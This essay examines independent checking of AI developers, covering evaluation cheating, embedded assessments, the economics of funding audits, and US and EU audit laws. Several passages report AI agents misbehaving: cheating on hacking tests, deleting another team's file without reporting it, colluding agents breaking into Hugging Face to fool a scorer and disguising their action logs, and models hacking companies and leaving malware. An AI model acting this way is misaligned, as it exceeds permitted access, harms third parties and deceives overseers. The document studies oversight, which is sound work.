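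Some in-house mistakes make models look more dangerous than they are. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit by the security company Dreadnode of 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute also reports finding cheating in all its capability evaluations. According to Kouremetis, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave near-perfect pass rates on a well-known hacking benchmark without an audit for cheating. If cheating inflated those rates, Anthropic overstated the danger, against its own interest. So outside replication has some value even when nobody suspects the developer of bias, because people miss things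 in their own work.

The evidence on developers' reports has limits. McCaslin also led the work on the STREAM standard, so one of the graders was applying her own checklist. The checklist covers only one type of test for one family of risks, and developers wrote the three reports before it existed. On the other hand, Reed and colleagues chose companies that were more open than most. Several competitors had published little or nothing to grade.

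### Comparing companies on the same test

A customer choosing between two models can't easily compare their in-house reports if each developer picked its own tests. An outside evaluator can run the same tests on every model.

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a version of this in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly released models and published the results. They tested the models through developer APIs, with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped simulated users with harmful projects more readily than its own models did, but it judged o3 at least as well behaved as its own models overall. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, which kept their error rate down but made them less useful.

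Rivals have a motive to find fault with each other, so results that favour the competitor are the most persuasive. Anthropic, for example, had nothing to gain by praising o3. The companies had also built these tests while working on their own models, which made the comparison uneven, and neither could see how the other used its models internally.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, covers many more developers. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, writes its own tests and keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them. Its cheating test measures how often an AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks by itself, takes a forbidden shortcut. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent that was supposed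 to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven lowest rates all belonged to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. With only 25 scenarios, the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, at 1.1%, is too small to mean much, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 62 points. Rates also differed widely between models from the same company. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, so a customer who read a favorable report about one Google model could be badly wrong about another.

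Gray Swan says it publishes every result. If so, readers don't need to discount its good results as in the insurer's example, because it would have published bad ones too. Readers have to trust the startup on this, although a model missing from a list of 20 would be easier to notice than a test missing from a system card.

These comparisons cover only what a model does after its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using an unreleased model internally, and that many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. A model might also behave better because it recognises that somebody is testing it. Outsiders can ask the developer about internal risks, but then they have to rely on its word. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, for example, part of its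 confidence came from OpenAI's answers to a checklist, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

### Checkers inside the building

An embedded assessment gives outsiders employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Banks, nuclear plants and food factories have long had on-site inspectors. Charnock and colleagues count METR's work at Anthropic in March 2026 as the first such assessment of a frontier AI developer.

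One METR staff member spent three weeks trying to get around some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several weaknesses that nobody had known about. METR described one of them as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a tester working from outside would probably have missed it. Anthropic's engineers had that knowledge and hadn't found it either. Somebody who spends three weeks trying to defeat a system will often notice things that its builders don't, even without being more skilled than they are.

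The exercise covered only part of the monitoring, and one person can't search very widely in three weeks. Its findings are good evidence that the weaknesses existed, but much poorer evidence of how many remained.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR combined the findings with unreleased information from developers and tests of models they had shared. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. A developer writing only about itself could not have assessed the industry this way.

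The second embedded assessment took place after OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) records that OpenAI first planned for them to spend two days on its premises. After they pointed out problems with the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided more data, and they worked there for six days in total.

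They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers. Agents also looked for ways to make the records of their actions look innocent. However, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

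Much of this came from about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, which nobody outside OpenAI could otherwise have read. But OpenAI provided the data and chose the dates, and almost all the transcripts covered a single week, 7 to 13 July. The investigators didn't examine the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in May or their continued compromise of OpenAI's systems after 13 July, both of which OpenAI had reported. They also had no mandate to judge OpenAI's safeguards or its plans for fixing them. Charnock and colleagues add that the investigators couldn't question the main model involved and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

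The investigation provides strong evidence about what the agents did that week but almost none about whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. To their credit, the investigators make this clear by listing what was out of scope and stating that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes. A reader who knows only that "independent experts investigated" could easily feel more reassured than the investigators intended.

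### Keeping the bad results in

Giving outside evaluators access helps the public only if their unfavorable findings are published. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators should publish detailed reports at least quarterly, keep editorial control and say whether any redaction matters to the conclusions. But they also mention exit clauses, under which a developer could withdraw before the findings appear, as one way to ease developers' worries.

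An exit clause could undo much of the benefit if it lets the developer withhold a failed check and bring in a new team. With the outsiders' test that passes 30% of inadequate safeguards, a published pass should leave the insurer 88% confident if the developer uses only one team. If the developer is willing to try up to two teams, that figure falls to 82%, assuming the teams make their mistakes independently. It falls to 78% with three teams and 75% with four, which is about as confident as the in-house report left the insurer. This would happen even if every team were honest. An easy remedy is to announce each check when it starts, much as METR did with its review of the risk report.

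A developer can also influence an outside check without suppressing it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, imagines an evaluator who worries that he won't be invited back unless his report is glowing, and argues that the sector's own independence rules can't deal with this. If such worries raised the share of inadequate safeguards that outsiders pass from 30% to 60%, a pass from them would raise the insurer's confidence only to 79%. That is still higher than after the developer's report, but the gap would shrink by nearly two-thirds.

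AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and to refuse any payment that depends on their findings. It also calls for them to disclose what access they had and to be free to say where they disagree with each other or with company staff.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's seven principles for outside assessors is that the company should get time to fix findings before publication. This is sensible for a weakness that somebody could exploit the next day. But if the report leaves out the original finding after the fix, readers will see a pass where there was a failure, much as they would with in-house testing.

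Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes basing these assessments on developers' own safety claims, with evaluators trying to verify or falsify each one in public. That would help with the scope problem at OpenAI, since readers could see which claims nobody had tested. Apollo warns that such assessments may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

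### What developers know better, and what checks cost them

Developers can reasonably reply that their staff built the systems, know where the weak points are likely to be and can work on them all year. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says that outside assessments can complement internal work but can't replace it. In its view, outsiders contribute independent methods, specialised expertise and a fresh look. It says that when they rerun a test, they find problems such as errors in the original setup and scores that change when someone slightly rewords a question.

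In the insurer's example, suppose the developers' knowledge lets them build a test that catches 90% of inadequate safeguards instead of 70%. If they still turn five in seven failures into published passes, the insurer's confidence in the safeguards after a pass rises only from 74% to 76%. Outsiders whose test catches only half of inadequate safeguards would bring it to 82%. But if the developers turned only one failure in five into a pass, their better test would bring it to 89%, slightly above the 88% from the outsiders' original test.

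A developer that publishes most of its bad results could be right that its own testing is at least as informative as an outsider's, but readers can't see how many bad results it had. It could help them somewhat by stating in advance what would count as a failure, which none of the three reports from 2025 did. This matters little to the engineers trying to make the system safer. They see all the results, so the more informative test is more useful to them, whoever runs it.

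Outside checks also cost developers money and staff time. Charnock and colleagues list vetting, special laptops, supervised rooms and the time of engineers, lawyers and managers. On-site evaluators may also overhear conversations about unrelated projects or learn how a company's engineers approach a problem, knowledge that is hard to forget and valuable to a rival. Companies can limit this risk by escorting visitors, checking what they take away and making them wait before they join a competitor. Employees can sometimes leave for a competitor directly, so an evaluator under strict rules may be the smaller risk. Working on-site may also protect some secrets, because remote testers need to send credentials over the internet, where somebody could steal them.

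The Frontier Model Forum points out that replicating a full set of tests takes a lot of time and computing power. Exact replication may be impossible when sharing the method would reveal trade secrets, and even with the method, AI models give somewhat different answers each time.

The risk of embarrassment is harder to remove. An evaluator may discover that a monitoring system failed after the company had publicly praised it, and a court may then demand the evaluator's notes. Charnock and colleagues cite a US federal court's order that the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a security breach. They accept that developers will largely have to live with this risk, since a check that could never find anything embarrassing would be worth very little. But as long as checks are voluntary, developers can avoid the risk by refusing them. Charnock and colleagues warn that this could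 reduce how many developers are willing to take part and the depth of access they allow.

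## Why too little checking is supplied

Even when a developer is willing to give checkers access, somebody has to pay them. Many scattered people would benefit from a published verdict, and each of them does best if somebody else pays.

A published verdict is a public good, so its total value is the sum of its value to each reader. That sum is very hard to collect because people can read the verdict without paying.

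Suppose a check costs $4 million, and five groups would use the result: insurers, hospitals, banks, software companies and a state government. Each values it at $1.5 million, so together they would gain $7.5 million, or $3.5 million more than the cost. But a group that paid alone would spend $4 million to get $1.5 million, so no group will pay for the check alone.

The five groups could split the cost of the check, each paying $800,000 and coming out $700,000 ahead. But a group does better still if the other four pay $1 million each, because it then gets the full $1.5 million benefit without paying. Economists call this free-riding. If all five groups try to do this, the check isn't done.

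With only five groups, a good organiser could probably solve this by asking each to pledge $800,000 and promising to cancel the check unless all five sign. A group that believed her would expect to lose its own $700,000 gain by refusing. This gets much harder with many beneficiaries. If the same $7.5 million benefit were spread over 5,000 firms, each would gain $1,500 and owe $800. Nobody would believe that the organiser would abandon a $4 million check because one clinic hadn't sent its $800, so each firm could safely keep its money. Finding and persuading 5,000 firms might also cost more than the check's $3.5 million net gain.

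### How much checking would be enough

The economist Paul Samuelson worked out in 1954 how much of a public good a society should produce. With an ordinary good, such as sandwiches, each buyer should stop when the next sandwich is worth only what it costs. With a public good everyone shares the same unit, so the right amount is the point at which the next unit's benefits to all users, added together, equal its cost. If MBᵢ(q) is the benefit to person i from a little more checking when there are already q units of it, MC(q) is the cost of that extra checking, and there are n people, the condition is:

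MB₁(q) + MB₂(q) + … + MBₙ(q) = MC(q)

Checks can only be added whole, so another is worth adding whenever its combined benefit to all the groups exceeds its cost. Suppose a first check of a model is worth $1.5 million to each of the five groups, a second check by a different team $1 million, and a third $600,000. The totals are $7.5 million, $5 million and $3 million. If each check costs $4 million, only the first two are worth having.

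If the insurers value the first check at $4.5 million, they will buy it by themselves, and the other four groups will read it for free. But the insurers won't buy the second check, which is worth only $1 million to them, although it is worth $5 million to the five groups together. The market then supplies one check where two would be better, and an observer who saw insurers paying for a published report might well conclude that private demand was supplying enough checking. Undersupplied public goods are often partly supplied in this way.

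The benefits are harder to estimate than to add up. Samuelson pointed out that people have a reason to understate what a public good is worth to them if they expect to pay accordingly. Opinion polls can overstate its worth, because respondents don't have to pay for what they support. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites a poll in which 86% of Americans favored mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if development slowed as a result. The poll doesn't show whether a second check of a particular model is worth $4 million. The dollar values in these examples are invented, and good real ones don't exist. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect too little checking, but it doesn't show how large the shortfall is.

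### The case that the market will provide it

Nobody would need to organise 5,000 firms if one party gained enough to pay for the whole check. The developer is the obvious candidate. If a credible pass would bring in $10 million of extra business, the developer should be willing to spend $4 million to get it. Developers already pay for some checks. Kalkar and colleagues write that outside evaluations typically take place because a company has opted in, or has commissioned and paid for them.

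A developer may also refuse a check because its model might fail. Suppose a check costs $4 million, a pass would gain the developer $10 million, and a published failure would lose it $20 million. The check pays for itself only if the developer is at least 80% sure of passing (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4). Developers with more doubts will refuse, and theirs are the models outsiders most need checked. If customers treat a refusal as a bad sign, so that refusing also costs $10 million in lost business, a developer should agree to a check if its chance of passing is above about 47%, but those with the riskiest models would still refuse.

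Insurers are the next candidate, and they have a good record. Fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories when it began testing electrical equipment in Chicago in the 1890s. They paid for fire damage, so safer wiring saved them money.

AI insurers would save much less of the total. Illinois's 2026 *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines catastrophic risk partly by a threshold of $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. If a check led to repairs that cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1%, it would save $10 million a year on average, so it would easily be worth buying for $4 million. But an insurer whose policy pays out at most $50 million would save only $500,000 a year, a twentieth of the benefit, so it wouldn't buy the check. Twenty such insurers could afford it together, but they would again have to agree on how to split the bill. Insurers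 that exclude AI-related harm from their policies would save nothing.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the most serious AI risks are difficult to insure today because insurers have no trusted outside basis for judging them. They expect such insurance to emerge once independent verification organizations (IVOs), bodies that a government designates or licenses to assess AI systems, judge those risks. (Freedman runs Fathom, a group that promotes IVOs.) This seems plausible, but if it's right, insurers are a poor source of initial funding for verification, because it has to be in place before they can sell the policies that would fund it.

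Large customers are more promising, at least for some kinds of check. A bank can refuse to sign a contract until somebody has tested the product. It most wants to know how the model performs in its own business. Kalkar and colleagues stress the importance of how a model is used, since one model may both draft emails and screen job applicants, and perhaps only the screening needs an independent check. They also argue that a finding about one use shouldn't automatically carry over to another.

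A check of one bank's lending software is probably close to a private good, because the bank gets most of the benefit and a hospital would learn little from the report. Banks may therefore buy roughly the right number of these checks. But a verdict on whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon applies wherever people use that model, and no single customer has much reason to pay for it.

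Kalkar and colleagues complain that recent American legislation concentrates too narrowly on catastrophic risks from the biggest developers and neglects the everyday harms of AI in use. Lawmakers have a partial economic defence, since catastrophic risk is where customers are least likely to pay for checks voluntarily. But the complaint is well founded for everyday harms to people who aren't customers. A rejected job applicant, for example, didn't buy the screening software, and the employer who did may never learn that it turned good people away.

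Customers who can afford a proper check may still be unable to buy one, because the developer holds the information. Kalkar and colleagues mention Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, which depended on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, for data about its automated system. The agency failed to give the state's Auditor General credible, complete and timely data when asked, which hampered later audits. Most customers have far less power than a state auditor. Even if the five groups raised their $4 million, they would still need the developer's consent.

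### Selling the verdict privately

A checker could get around free-riding by selling confidential copies to the five groups instead of publishing. At $1 million each, it would collect $5 million and cover its costs, and each buyer would still come out $500,000 ahead. Many research firms sell information this way.

The drawback of any confidential test is that people who don't buy the results can't use them. A clinic that values the verdict at $20,000 won't pay $1 million for it. Confidential results also tend to leak. If an insurer learns of a failure and doubles the developer's premium, rival insurers can learn something from the premium without buying the report.

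Buyers have little reason to share bad news, either. A bank that learns of a serious flaw in a model can quietly switch to another or bargain for a discount, and it may prefer that its competitors not find out. Other users then keep using the model without knowing about the flaw.

Bad news can be very valuable to people who never paid for it. Freedman and Hadfield describe how OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026 prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic found that its models had hacked three other companies some months before. A contractor had mistakenly put a test environment online. The models took data from one company and left malware at another, and nobody noticed at the time. If only a few subscribers bound by confidentiality agreements had learned of OpenAI's failure, Anthropic might not have looked.

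Private buyers also undervalue methods. Once a team has worked out how to catch an agent cheating on a test, other teams can easily copy the technique. But a client who wants one verdict has no reason to pay for a clear write-up of how the checker reached it, and a checker that publishes its techniques helps its competitors. Some secrecy is necessary, as with Gray Swan's private test questions, but a commercial checker will probably keep more secret than it needs to.

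Private demand is likely to work adequately for checks of a particular product in a particular business, where the buyer bears most of any harm. It reflects only a small part of the value of checks for rare disasters, and it favors developers who already expect to pass.

### A checker that a charity pays for

An outsider who is neither buying nor selling could also supply the missing information. *Saints and Markets* (Feddersen and Gilligan, 2001) models such an outsider, called an activist, in a market for credence goods in the hidden-attribute sense, such as the organic carrots discussed earlier. The model is the closest formal counterpart to a checker funded by donations, such as METR.

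Feddersen and Gilligan model the market as a non-cooperative game with incomplete information, in which firms, consumers and an activist each choose what suits them, without binding agreements, and don't all know the same things. They find that the activist can change what firms produce and what consumers buy, and can make the market as a whole better off. Some firms may even offer a better version of the hidden characteristic than others.

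A firm can have reason to pay for something its customers can never see. In an example much simpler than Feddersen and Gilligan's, customers would together pay $30 million a year more for a model if they believed its developer had built it carefully. Being careful costs the developer $12 million a year. Without a checker, the developer would take the $30 million and skip the care, and customers, knowing this, would refuse to pay extra.

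Now suppose a nonprofit checks the developer in half of all years, chosen at random, and publishes what it finds. A careless developer has a 50% chance of exposure, which would cost it the $30 million, so carelessness costs it $15 million a year on average. That is more than the $12 million it saves, so it takes care. Customers can work this out, and they pay the extra even in years without a check. The nonprofit needs to check at least 40% of the time for this to work. A rival developer can still sell a cheaper, careless model to customers who don't mind, so the two products differ in a way that neither set of customers can observe.

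Care is worth $30 million to customers and costs $12 million. That $18 million gain far exceeds the cost of checking, which is $2 million a year for a $4 million check every other year. None of the gain goes to the nonprofit, so it needs donors. If the scheme works, every report is favorable, so a donor who saw ten in a row might reasonably wonder what the money was for, even though the care would stop if the donations did.

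So far we have assumed that the checker is honest and accurate. But a nonprofit might be biased against developers, perhaps because its donors are afraid of AI. If it wrongly condemns a quarter of the careful developers it checks, and customers believe its reports, a careless developer still loses $15 million a year on average, but a careful one now loses $3.75 million. Being careful then saves a developer only $11.25 million, which is less than it costs, so the developer stops being careful. A nonprofit might instead be too friendly, perhaps because it relies on developers for access. If it clears a quarter of the careless developers it checks, the average penalty for carelessness also falls to $11.25 million, and the developer again stops being careful.

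In this example, false alarms and false clearances are equally harmful, and either one ruins the scheme if it happens more than 20% of the time. More frequent checks can partly make up for these errors. If a nonprofit with the same false-alarm rate checked in 60% of years, carelessness would cost $13.5 million more than care, which is enough. It also helps if the bias is well known, because customers can then discount a hostile checker's accusations and place extra trust in its praise.

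The example depends on customers being willing to pay $30 million more for care. When the harm falls on bystanders, customers may be willing to pay nothing extra, in which case exposure doesn't reduce the developer's sales. The nonprofit can still inform regulators, courts and voters, but its influence then depends on how they respond rather than on the market. Feddersen and Gilligan's result is therefore more encouraging about chatbots that leak customers' records than about models that could help a terrorist. It also doesn't guarantee that anyone will donate. Donors can free-ride on each other as insurers can, and those who give have their own priorities.

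### Requiring somebody to buy

A government can end the free-riding by making developers buy checks. Developers then pass the cost on to customers through prices, so the people who benefit share it without having to organise. A $1 million audit costs a company with $500 million in revenue 0.2% of its revenue. But a mandate supplies a public good only if the public sees the result, and existing measures differ greatly in how much they make public. Kalkar and colleagues survey the American laws and bills, some of which require checks and some of which only license the checkers. The main European measure is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025.

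| Measure | Who must buy what | Whether the public sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, signed July 2026 | Large developers must buy a compliance audit every year from 2028 | Yes, a summary and a redacted report |
| California SB 813, enacted September 2026 | Nobody has to buy anything; checkers can apply for official designation | No guarantee, since no check has to happen |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Companies that sign agree to external evaluation of their riskiest models, with exceptions | In part, through summaries |
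| FRONTIER AI Act, introduced July 2026 | Very large developers would have to undergo an assessment by a licensed IVO every six months | Kalkar and colleagues' summary doesn't cover this |
| White House accord, dates set December 2026 | Six companies pledged to hire an external auditor by 31 December | The announced dates include none for publication |

The Illinois law is the strongest of these, whether in force or forthcoming. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that it goes further than California's and New York's laws by requiring a yearly independent audit. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditor and the company can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the verdict. The auditor can see unredacted versions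 of everything the company publishes under the act, though the company may require auditors to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

The auditor's report must describe the audit methods, any conflicts of interest and any material departures from the law. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must post a copy and a summary. It can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. Under the audit provisions, even the state's Attorney General, who enforces the act, has a right only to the redacted report.

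The auditor mainly has to judge whether the company complied with the act. The act requires a company to write, publish and follow a safety framework, but lets the company decide in that framework what level of danger should trigger safeguards. A developer could set lax thresholds, follow them and pass. In the terms of the credence-goods experiments, such an audit catches overcharging much better than undertreatment.

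The audit could be much more useful because the same section of the act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable ones made in good faith. Auditors must assess compliance with the whole section, so on a literal reading they would have to ask whether words such as "very low" mislead the public. It isn't clear whether they will interpret their job so broadly, and the first audits are more than a year away.

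The penalties are modest. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An audit in which outsiders read internal documents and interview staff costs about $1 million or more, so a company that skipped it might save as much as its first fine. Large companies will probably comply anyway, to avoid embarrassment.

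Buyers also can't easily tell a good checker from a bad one, a problem California's SB 813 addresses. It lets an organisation become an officially designated independent verification organisation (IVO) by showing a state agency its expertise, independence and documented methods. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from conducting or offering AI audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. These laws could increase private demand by making a checker's seal more believable. But they don't address free-riding, and a burdensome register could keep small checkers out.

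Connecticut's pilot scheme gives companies a reason to buy verification. The state can approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), and a company that passes their assessment can get what Kalkar and colleagues call "evidentiary support" in civil lawsuits. This support costs the state very little and makes a pass more valuable, but it gives companies no reason to publish a failure.

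Signing the EU Code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose what the act calls systemic risk, in addition to doing their own testing. The two main exceptions are when the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, and when the company searched early but couldn't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception means that if evaluators are scarce, the duty to use them can lapse. The European regulator, the AI Office, receives the company's full report on the model and any available reports from the outside evaluators. The public gets only a summary, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

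The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, would create steadier demand for checking. Very large developers would need an assessment every six months from an IVO licensed through the Department of Commerce. Freedman and Hadfield say that these checkers would evaluate whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds, a question the Illinois audit mostly leaves out. They also value the bill because it would create a market for checking and so draw engineers and auditors into the field. That could matter a good deal, since specialists have little reason to build a career on occasional invitations from developers.

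An earlier discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also relied on licensed IVOs. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it would protect IVOs from lawsuits except over willful misconduct. This protection would make it cheaper to become an IVO, but it would also reduce liability for careless checking.

The White House has so far relied on promises. In September 2026 it reached an agreement with leading AI companies that included independent audits. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and that the administration announced no means of enforcing it. Londono (2026) welcomes it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves other questions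 unanswered.

In December the administration and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) added deadlines. The companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place, so the auditors may start work a month before there are agreed standards. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

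One advantage of the pledge is that it should put auditors to work a year before the Illinois requirement begins. But a company could receive a damning report, never publish it, and still have kept its promise to hire an auditor. In Illinois it would have to publish at least a redacted version. Even there, the developer chooses its own auditor, and nothing in the act's audit provisions stops it from choosing a different one the next year.

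## How the choice of payer affects the verdict

A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can reward leniency by hiring the auditor again. This arrangement, called auditee-pays, is also normal for company accounts and credit ratings. Economists disagree about how much harm it does, and some argue that buyers learn more when sellers pay for certificates than when buyers pay for them.

### How little an honest certifier can reveal

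A certifier can be truthful and still unhelpful. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, analysed a certifier with no competitors that chooses how much to publish about the products it tests. Under some conditions, its most profitable policy is to reveal only whether a product meets a minimal standard.

Suppose five developers sell products worth $10 million, $30 million, $50 million, $70 million and $90 million. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they would pay the average, $50 million, for any of them. If the certifier publishes the exact value of each product it tests, it can earn at most $90 million, by charging $30 million to each of the best three developers. (The other two do better by staying untested.)

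The certifier can instead sell a seal that means only that a product is worth at least $10 million, which is true of all five. If buyers assume that a product without the seal is the worst one, a developer without it can charge only $10 million instead of $50 million. Each developer will therefore pay up to $40 million for the seal, and the certifier earns up to $200 million. Buyers still pay $50 million for each product and learn nothing from the seal.

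*Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) points out that the market in Lizzeri's model already works as well as it can without certificates, so certification only moves money from sellers to the certifier. When better information would allow more worthwhile sales, a certifier that can charge a different fee for each grade earns the most by revealing everything. Lizzeri's result is therefore most worrying for seals that companies need regardless of what the seals reveal. A procurement rule that required an AI safety seal without specifying what it had to reveal could create such a seal.

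A certifier can also leave buyers poorly informed by testing too few sellers. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) models a profit-seeking certifier that earns the most when only some sellers learn their own quality. Buyers then cannot distinguish sellers who withhold bad results from those who never took the test, as in Dye's argument about silence. A regulator who wanted buyers to know as much as possible would choose a less precise test, because more sellers would take it and a missing result would be stronger evidence of low quality. For AI, this suggests that outsiders could learn more from a fairly rough check of every developer than from an excellent check of two or three.

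### Shopping for a good rating

Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. In *The Credit Ratings Game* (2010; final version 2012), Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro reached nearly the opposite conclusion about credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a bond is to default. In their model, as in the industry they describe, an agency shows the bond's issuer its proposed rating, and the issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors understand how this affects ratings, but others take ratings at face value, perhaps because they manage other people's pensions and their own pay hardly depends on the outcome.

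Two agencies can then serve investors worse than one. A second rating could give them more information, but it also gives the issuer another chance at a good rating, and the trusting investors never hear about the bad one. The two models give different results because Lizzeri's certifiers commit in advance to a rule about what they will reveal, whereas rating agencies do not.

The agencies in Bolton and colleagues' model can also inflate ratings, and only concern for their reputations restrains them. Suppose a checker of AI systems finds that a developer's safeguards are inadequate. Reporting this would cost it a $1 million contract. If it reports a pass and the safeguards then fail in public, it loses $5 million of future business. A purely selfish checker will be honest only if the chance of a public failure is above 20%. Concern for its reputation might therefore keep it honest about a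 customer-service chatbot that often leaks records. For a disaster with a 1% chance, the checker's expected loss is only $50,000, so reputation offers outsiders very little protection where they most need it.

Bolton and colleagues also find that agencies inflate ratings more for important clients and during booms, when more investors are trusting and failures are less likely to expose anyone. One American investigation of securities backed by risky mortgages found that twelve firms had arranged 80% of a sample of deals, so an agency that upset one of them risked losing a lot of business. There are even fewer leading AI developers, so a verifier paid by them could depend heavily on each one.

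New York's attorney general tried to fix the problem in 2008 by getting the three main agencies to charge issuers up front, whatever the rating. In the model, this removes the reason to inflate ratings because the agency has already been paid, but the issuer can still collect several ratings and publish the best. Bolton and colleagues would therefore also require disclosure of every rating an issuer requests. They also want oversight of the agencies' methods, because an agency with a guaranteed fee has less reason to work carefully. Illinois's AI audit law bars fees that depend on the verdict and requires publication, but developers can still replace their auditors.

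### The case for letting sellers pay

Stahl and Strausz compare a market in which only sellers can buy a certificate with one in which only buyers can. They assume the certifier is always honest. Akerlof's used-car example helps explain their argument. Good cars are worth $100 to buyers and $70 to their owners, lemons are worth $20, and half the cars are lemons.

If sellers buy the certificates, the owner of a good car will pay up to $30 for one, because a certified car can sell for $100. The owner of a lemon won't buy one. Buyers can therefore tell good cars from lemons, even though nobody tested the lemons, and every good car sells.

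If buyers pay for certification, owners of good cars ask a high price, and so do some owners of bad ones. If buyers always checked, the dishonest sellers would be scared off, and checking would then be a waste of money. So buyers check only some of the time, and some of them pay the high price for a bad car. The certifier has no reason to reduce this uncertainty, because unsure buyers are its best customers. Stahl and Strausz show that it sets its fee at the level that makes the market least transparent.

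The same reasoning favours checks that AI developers ask for. A developer that declines to be checked gives outsiders a hint about its safeguards, whereas a bank's failure to commission a test says something only about the bank. (White, an economist cited by Stahl and Strausz, mentions the spread of photocopiers, which made paid reports easy to share, as one possible reason why rating agencies stopped charging investors and began charging issuers in the 1970s.)

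The argument is limited to certifiers that charge more than their costs, and checks for buyers can be the better arrangement when somebody subsidises them. Stahl and Strausz give the example of Stiftung Warentest, a German consumer organisation that sells its test results to the public and receives some government money. It used to order products for testing from their makers, but it noticed that the makers were tampering with them and now buys them in shops.

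The model's other limit is that it assumes the certifier is honest. Stahl and Strausz call corruption of the certifier "a primary concern" but leave it out because it depends on the details of each industry. They conclude that having buyers pay instead of sellers makes sense only if corruption is significantly worse when sellers pay, and we can't determine from theory how much worse it is.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

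The best evidence comes from Indian factories. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The rules already included the kind of safeguards people now propose for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its licence.

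The audits were still nearly worthless. Among plants that reported a payment, the average was about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. The regulator hardly read the reports.

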